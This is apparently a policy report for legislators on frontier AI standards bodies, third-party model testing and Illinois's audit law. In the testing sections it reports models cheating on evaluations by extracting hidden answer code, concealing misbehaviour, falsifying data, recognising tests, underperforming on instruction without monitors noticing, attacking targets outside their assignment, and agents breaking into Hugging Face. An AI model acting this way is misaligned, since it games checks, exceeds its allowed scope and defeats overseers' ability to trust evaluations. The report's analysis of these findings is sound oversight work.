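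ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint AI committee called SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and companies can hire a certifier to confirm that they follow it. The certificate covers the company's management system and does not limit what its models may do. A newer project is more relevant to severe risks. Bertuzzi reports that officials at an international plenary in Singapore identified gaps in testing and proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking generative AI and attacking it to find flaws. At ISO's usual pace, the committee would need about three years to finish it.

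SC 42 can build on developers' safety frameworks and existing international risk-management standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. The developers' frameworks have more specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, while the older standards offer settled procedures for assessing and recording risk.

China's Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes national cybersecurity standards, has gone furthest in setting numerical pass marks. Under its 2024 document on generative AI services, a provider must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a random sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

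Most of those 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so a model could get full marks and still be good at hacking. TC260 discusses weapons and loss of control in a separate governance framework, which has no such pass marks. Still, an inspector can check a 95% refusal rate in an afternoon, and the European and American texts lack a requirement that is this easy to check. But a company can pass by training its model on questions like those in the test, without making the model much safer.

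Experts on JTC 21 usually join through national standards bodies, and their employers usually pay for their time. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. Companies didn't necessarily decide the content, since committees work by consensus and rival companies want different things. But a campaign group with four employees usually can't send someone to meetings for three years, as a large company can. The EU already pays a few consumer, worker and environmental organisations to take part in standards work, and could extend this funding to independent AI researchers.

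Outsiders also struggle to find out what happened in the meetings. The European Ombudsman took up a complaint from an organisation that had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in developing AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By then EN 18286 had been in force for six weeks. An organiser who wants scrutiny to affect the text should publish, from the start, drafts, members' employers and the reasons for rejecting comments.

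### Guidance from NIST and CAISI

A government institute can work faster because it doesn't need the votes of national delegations. Its staff can write a draft, take public comments for a month or two, and revise it. NIST published its general AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework sorts a company's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. This helps the company organise its work, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

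NIST's July 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which it revised in January 2025, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. It says developers should predict a model's dangerous abilities before training it, plan how to prevent its theft, and release it only once the risk of misuse is under control. These recommendations are sensible but voluntary, though a state auditor or attorney general could use them to judge a developer's practices.

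*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for giving government safety institutes a central role in several parallel international efforts, to keep the resulting standards consistent. The institutes have technical staff and no products to sell, but they depend on whoever is in office. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

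In a blueprint of 2 June 2026, OpenAI asked the federal government to strengthen CAISI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the company also wanted Congress to write the main state laws into federal law and then bar states from regulating separately. Within weeks, attention had moved to a different kind of institution.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by them.

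In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes how the body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored high enough as frontier-class. This would include efficient models that fall below the laws' computation thresholds. Other models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train for them.

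Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Kahn gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much larger commitment. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the US. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Earlier government action helps to explain why, since a known 30-day review looks more attractive than an unpredictable intervention. In June the US government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and it had pressed OpenAI to change another before release. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting,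 says both companies thought these measures excessive.

The same report describes a White House plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. In comments Kahn published, Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with volunteers but said the proposal needed independent audits and "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

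### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House plan stalled. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against it. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, adds that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in.

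The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* says the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

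According to 李's summary, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and approve auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough, and nobody had settled how CAISI and the authority would divide the work.

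The definition of a frontier model was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would probably be left out of the first round of assessments but could be included later if their models reached the threshold. The list of possible leaders included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

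Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers for the authority. By early December they had not announced a launch, so its known functions are still only planned.

### How FINRA's supervision works

FINRA is private, but federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join it. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which can reject them. The SEC also inspects FINRA, hears appeals from firms it has punished, and can remove its officers or withdraw its registration. A firm that loses before the SEC can go to court.

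| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokerages, by law | Volunteers, then anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Not decided |
| Outside approval of rules | SEC | Not specified | None reported |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release without a pass, once compulsory | Not announced |
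| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Under discussion |

The companies borrowed FINRA's funding model for the planned authority but included no equivalent of the SEC, whose supervision makes FINRA's rulings enforceable. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, and a competitor that thought a rule unfair could appeal only to a court.

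Adding the SEC as a supervisor later would probably require a new law from Congress, because the SEC's powers concern securities and don't extend to approving rules on testing AI. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, but this overlooks the electricity grid. In 2005 Congress authorised a private body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write reliability standards, which bind power companies once a federal energy commission approves them. This body may be a better model for AI than FINRA, because its purpose is to prevent rare and very large technical failures.

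### Speed, expertise and money

The best argument for an industry body is that it could start soon. An organisation with its own staff and no national delegations could plausibly issue quarterly updates, whereas JTC 21 spent more than three years on one quality-management standard. Many of the people who can test frontier models already work for AI companies or for organisations close to them. Testing also needs expensive computing, which is why Hassabis expects funding to come "mostly" from industry.

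Independence from government could be an advantage too. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits more than a regulator under White House control. The turnover at CAISI makes concern about White House control reasonable. A president who can replace a regulator because of their past employer might also pressure the agency to favour a friendly company. But an authority founded by three companies is independent only of the president, and a legislator should ask how it would become independent of its founders.

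Some of the speed comes from consulting fewer people. That is acceptable for a test protocol the body can fix next quarter, but much harder to defend for a decision about how much risk the public should bear.

### Capture by the companies that pay

A body that depends on a few companies for funding may write tests that those companies already pass. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. This can happen without bribery, because the staff know who funds next year's budget and the companies know which tests their models would fail.

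FINRA's record gives the critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than full compliance. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms in the first year the label was available. FINRA had applied it to none of them. SLCG's clients include people who sue brokers, so its judgement of the 13 isn't neutral, but it is still striking that FINRA labelled none. This happened even though the SEC had the power to intervene.

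The Council on Foreign Relations proposes separating three jobs that an AI standards body might combine. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, and evaluation would be separate from both. This is a good division because it puts the companies' money where it is most useful, in expensive computing, and keeps it out of decisions about what counts as safe or tested, where it would do the most harm. Its weakness is that the specifications need another source of funding, since the proposal rules out the richest one. A legislature could fund them from taxes at modest cost, because writing definitions takes far less computing than running a laboratory.

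Public members on the board would help less than one might expect from their number. FINRA has a majority of public governors, yet critics worry that these governors' interests can shift over time. Capture would show more clearly in two years of reviews in which no founder's model failed, needed changes or missed its release date.

### Barriers for smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez competes with the three companies creating the body, but so do almost all critics who understand the problem well.

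The exemption for models behind the frontier partly addresses the objection, because a start-up with a modest model would have nothing to submit. But once it catches up, it faces rules that its rivals wrote around their own way of working. For example, Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical weaknesses after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it overnight, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. A standard that required a quick fix for every user would therefore in effect exclude open-weight models.

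Such a rule might still be right. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, being unable to withdraw it is dangerous, and a standard shouldn't ignore that danger to be fair to competitors. It would be better to base the requirement on the model's measured danger and let developers meet it in any way that works. Open-weight developers should also have votes when the authority defines "frontier model", since that definition determines whom all the other rules affect.

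### The antitrust question

American antitrust law is fairly tolerant of competitors who write standards together. Hovenkamp explains that courts judge genuine standard-setting under the "rule of reason", so a plaintiff must show that the group has market power and that the standard actually restricts competition in price or quality. In *Eliason*, a leading case, an appeals court upheld a sanitation organisation's standards for commercial refrigerators. A manufacturer whose design had failed needed to show discrimination or conduct that was plainly anticompetitive.

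The tolerance ends when competitors rig the process. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes at a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, regardless of merit. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors submitted false statements that led an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve. Both cases led to antitrust liability. An AI authority could easily repeat the mistake in *Allied Tube* if three founders held most of the votes and rejected an open-weight competitor without recording a technical reason.

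An agreement to slow down is much riskier than a shared test. Three developers who agree on how to measure hacking ability can each still release whatever they like, but if they agree to train nothing larger for six months, they have agreed to limit competition. Hovenkamp thinks a bare agreement of this kind is unlikely to work. He doesn't trust competitors to choose the right amount of innovation, because they would choose whatever amount is most profitable. Hassabis put shared testing and agreed slowdowns into one body.

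Some companies have therefore sought an antitrust exemption. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even beneficial work such as joint testing. But Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to another Law360 headline, the administration has called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

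Antitrust specialists are calmer but mostly reach the same conclusion. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption, and many welcomed guidance from the agencies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One expert objected even to weighing safety against lost competition, because the Supreme Court has been unwilling to accept such trade-offs and because other industries would soon seek the same treatment for their own good causes. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

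Operating without government supervision would weaken the planned authority's legal position. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix brokers' commissions, largely because Congress had given the SEC the power to review the rates and the SEC was using it. The planned authority could not make that argument. A 2004 statute spares standards organisations from triple damages, but only if they notify the government, are open and balanced, and offer appeals, and it doesn't protect their member companies.

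The founders could avoid most of this risk by limiting the authority to running tests, setting reporting rules and publishing results. Each developer would then decide alone whether to delay a model, and only a government could require all of them to slow down.

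## Testing models in independent laboratories

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may or may not test models itself. Other organisations already test them, nearly always with the developer's permission. A legislator who receives their results needs to know who paid for the tests, how much of the model the testers could examine, and whether they were free to publish what they found.

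### Who tests, who pays and who may publish

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the most experienced government tester. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that it has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023 and has shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and has renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions are useful because testers learn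 little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses every question about hacking.

Among private testers, METR studies whether AI agents could escape human control, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and the security company Gray Swan mostly tries to break models' safeguards. Traditional test houses, which have long checked products such as lifts and medical devices, are also entering the field. Germany's TÜV inspection companies founded TÜV AI.Lab in 2023, mainly to prepare tests for the AI Act's high-risk systems. LNE, France's national testing laboratory, belongs to the country's AI evaluation institute, INESIA. The test houses know how to run a laboratory but have much less experience with frontier models.

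| Tester | Who pays | Usual access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British taxpayers | Models before and after release, by agreement | Mostly the developer, in summary; AISI publishes some results |
| CAISI | US taxpayers | The same, sometimes without safeguards | Mostly the developer, in summary; CAISI publishes some results |
| METR | Donors; developers provide free use of their models | Models before release and, in some projects, internal ones | METR, often after the developer's review |
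| Apollo Research | Grants and contract work | Models before release, often for days | Often the developer, in summary |
| Gray Swan | Customers and investors | Mostly released models | Gray Swan |
| Test houses such as TÜV and LNE | Usually the manufacturer; the state also funds LNE | Whatever the contract provides | Usually the client decides |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out payment for this work. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

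Testers who use only public products don't need permission. Gray Swan writes its own questions, keeps them private, runs them on new releases and publishes every result, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, also tested public products and got detailed plans for attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026). Nobody could veto these findings, but they came after the products were on sale.

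A US executive order of June 2026 set up a more secretive arrangement, in which security agencies measure models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If a model scores above the threshold, participating developers give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake, because the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House also completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

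### One test from start to finish

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its pre-deployment test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring went wrong, and METR explained how.

The testers first had to name a harm, and they chose catastrophic loss of control. This would become more likely if a model could do AI research without people and so speed up the development of its successors. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for this ability under "AI self-improvement".

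Testers cannot safely stage the harm itself, so they choose a task that stands in for it. METR used software tasks of very different lengths and summarised the results as a "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Software is only a rough substitute for research, which also involves deciding what is worth trying.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one that refuses less) and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It also answered a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

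Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined criminal would do the same. This process, called elicitation, means giving the model good tools, enough time and several attempts, and getting past its refusals. OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up its coding tool. Refusals alone can have a large effect on scores, as a biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. Astra, a later model, scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the warning threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, above the threshold.

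METR's trouble came in scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
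| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the range in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

METR still had to compare the model with the threshold, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach the Critical level. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on evidence from the company whose model was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further and placed the model below "High", the level beneath Critical.

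METR could not have settled the matter with a better score alone, because OpenAI defines the threshold in words, not hours. Some other thresholds are numerical. OpenAI set a warning level of 31% on a virology test, roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. Astra scored 56%. It passed three of four such levels, so OpenAI treated its biological abilities as "High". A numerical limit is easier to check, but its value depends on how well answers to written questions reflect ability in a real laboratory. Verbal thresholds get harder to apply as models approach them. Anthropic admitted that deciding whether its Mythos 5 model could help create novel weapons was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

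The last step is reporting. A company that has signed the EU code must include its test results in the model report it sends to the AI Office. METR published its findings, including that the model had concealed misbehaviour. It found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and disclosed it. That assessment looks too generous, because fifteen days later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to conclude that the agents were its own. But METR had also warned that a test before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade the developer's monitoring.

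### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a laboratory runs a model 300 times and it never does the forbidden thing. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the same shortcut works for any large number of clean runs. If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. It would take three million clean runs to show that the model fails at most about once a day.

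The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a laboratory writes ten scenarios and repeats each 30 times, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than ten runs would. The upper bound is then about 26%, the same as for the ten attempts a committee might make during a hearing.

Test runs must resemble real use. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data, according to results OpenAI published. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that bad data would cause, Astra falsified nothing. That result alone would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 150 in a million uses. But in 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate equivalent to 1,700 in a million. A legislator who heard only the first result would badly underestimate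 the problem, since few users explain to a model why it shouldn't invent data.

Averages are even less useful against attackers, who can keep trying. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For deliberate misuse, the number of hours a skilled attacker needed to get through is a better measure.

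### Why results mislead

Testers often have very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published access periods, though an AI model did most of the research. AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI had a week. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which was unusually long but still short of the 20 business days in the EU code.

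Developers also keep changing the product while outsiders test it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards against hacking, but AISI had not been able to verify the final configuration (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). Testing can continue after release, but that is too late for an open-weight model.

A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, tools or further training might bring out more. If the score was still rising when the testers ran out of time or money, they haven't found the model's limit. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some early versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software.

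Some models recognise that they are in a test. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned that it might be in one in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Given these figures and a three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also found that Astra could follow instructions to underperform without its monitors noticing. Nobody has shown that it does this unprompted, but the finding weakens any argument that a low score proves low ability.

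Bad test results can also mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. In simulated hacking exercises, AISI saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly forbade it. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the rate of 60 in 499 overstates the real danger. But AISI noted that other developers' models had done damage after wrongly calling a real environment simulated, and it was running more experiments to find out which explanation fits Astra.

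Finally, testers depend on the developers' goodwill. Most outside tests happen because a company volunteers or pays for them, and either way the company controls the terms, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A tester who publishes embarrassing findings may not be invited back. METR was unusually open about this. It said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

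One proposed remedy is to let testers work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving them roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents, because a test through an outside connection can't examine how a developer uses its models internally. METR piloted something similar in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* objects that working on the company's premises and terms makes it normal for developers to define what independent testing is for. Both points are right. Inside access gives better evidence, but legislators should want the law to guarantee both that access and the right to publish, so that a company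 can't withdraw either after a bad report.

### Whether two laboratories get the same result

National institutes have worked together since 2024, but they have learned more about methods than about whether their results agree. The AI Security Institute records that in November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They ran separate, complementary tests, which covered more ground in a short time but left few results to compare.

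A wider network of national institutes then held three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 in areas such as academic knowledge and performance in several languages. The second compared safeguards across languages, and the third examined AI agents for risks including fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking. The participants found that apparently minor choices, such as an agent's settings or whether a person or another model marks the answers, could affect the results. Laboratories that haven't agreed on these choices are therefore likely to get different scores.

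METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show that two laboratories with the same transcripts could have reported 11 hours and more than 270 hours without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Two laboratories using identical methods can still get different scores. If a model succeeds half the time and each laboratory makes 100 independent attempts, chance alone can put their scores 14 percentage points apart. Reducing that gap to two points would take about 4,800 attempts each. A legislator who sees a ten-point difference between two small tests therefore shouldn't assume that one laboratory is incompetent.

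In a better joint exercise, each laboratory would first run the same written procedure on the same frozen version of a model. The laboratories would then swap transcripts and grade each other's. The first step would reveal differences in how they run the test, and the second would reveal differences in what they count as success or cheating.

### When a test changed a release or a rule

The clearest recent examples of tests with serious consequences come from developers, who ran the tests and chose the response themselves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by isolating and encrypting the model more strictly, monitoring its work, and requiring a test of its behaviour before internal use. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. According to its documentation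 for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided against a general release because the model's abilities had increased so much, and limited access to a group of partners working on cyber defence.

Outside tests have had much less visible effect. The UK government says that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is plausible but hard to check because most of the findings are private. Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such effects in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which covers 449 reports by institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had documented no specific and proportionate response that it linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a slightly larger group of 211 findings, and only one had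 led to binding action.

Companies probably do more than these figures show. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, and has good reason not to reveal how it worked. But legislators can't give developers credit for repairs that nobody outside the company can see. A law could easily remedy this by requiring the developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, say what it changed or why it changed nothing, and let the tester check the repair. Confidential answers could go to the regulator.

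### What accreditation would add

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or COFRAC in France, checks that a laboratory is competent and impartial, and accredits it for particular methods. A chemistry laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in water but not pesticides in food.

The most useful requirement for AI testing would be a validated method, written down before the test. The laboratory would then have to decide how to count cheating before it saw the scores. It would also have to estimate its uncertainty and, whenever it declared a pass or fail, state its decision rule for borderline results. Suppose the law set a limit of 30 hours on METR's scale. By METR's usual count, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11.3 hours, but the interval around that estimate reaches 40 hours. One rule would pass the model on the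 central estimate, while a stricter one would fail it because the interval extends past the limit. Legislators should choose the rule themselves, because it determines who bears the risk of a mistake.

Accredited laboratories must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible, which would make the joint exercises routine. They must identify and address pressures on their impartiality. The standard allows clients to pay for testing, as most manufacturers do, but it would be harder to reconcile with a developer's right to block conclusions.

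Accreditation wouldn't give anyone access to a model or settle how much danger is acceptable. There are also few stable methods to accredit, and a procedure that takes a year to validate may be useless by then. Accreditation bodies partly address this with "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory modify its methods within agreed limits without a new assessment each time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead propose a dedicated accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several tiers and specialities. The paper's many contributors include an employee of UL Solutions, an American testing company that could gain business from such a scheme.

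Safeguards would be the easiest thing to test first. A laboratory can measure how often a model complies with a fixed, private set of forbidden requests, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement within days. Tests for deception are much less ready, because nobody yet knows how to correct for a model that recognises the test.

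## Auditing a developer's safety practices

A laboratory can find that a model solves 40 out of 50 dangerous problems, but it usually can't find out whether the developer saw a similar score before release, who inside the company read it, or whether anyone switched on the safeguards the company had promised for such a score. An auditor has to read the company's records and talk to its staff to answer those questions.

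Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. How much the auditors will verify depends on details in the statute.

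### One audit year in Illinois

Suppose a developer has a frontier model and had $2 billion in revenue in 2027. From 1 January 2028, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. For example, if it had enough revenue in 2027 and starts training its first frontier model on 1 June 2028, the duty begins on 30 August.

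The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing the audit. The framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no conduct to examine. A developer that hired an auditor in December 2028 and received the report in June 2029 would apparently comply with the law, and the public would not see the findings until July 2029. Legislators who copy this clause should specify both the period the audit covers and the deadline for the report.

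The audit covers one section of the act, which sets out the developer's duties on its framework, transparency reports, regular summaries of risk from internal use, and honest statements about risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents to the state, unless its own framework commits it to doing so. This omission is strange after the summer of 2026, especially since Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

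The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a firm that earns $10 million a year advising a developer may also audit it for $1 million. Since 2002, following the Enron scandal, US law has barred accountants from selling most kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit.

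There is also no rule against auditors reviewing their own work. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If a laboratory tested a model as one of those third parties and later audited the developer, it would be judging whether its own test met the commitments in the framework.

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for a document that describes how to defeat a safeguard, but if they applied to every document, the auditor would have no file to support its conclusions. The act also requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and accountants' standards require auditors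 to document their evidence, so an auditor has a good argument against a general ban on notes. The act covers materials but gives no express right to interview employees or query a model, so an auditor should put both in the contract.

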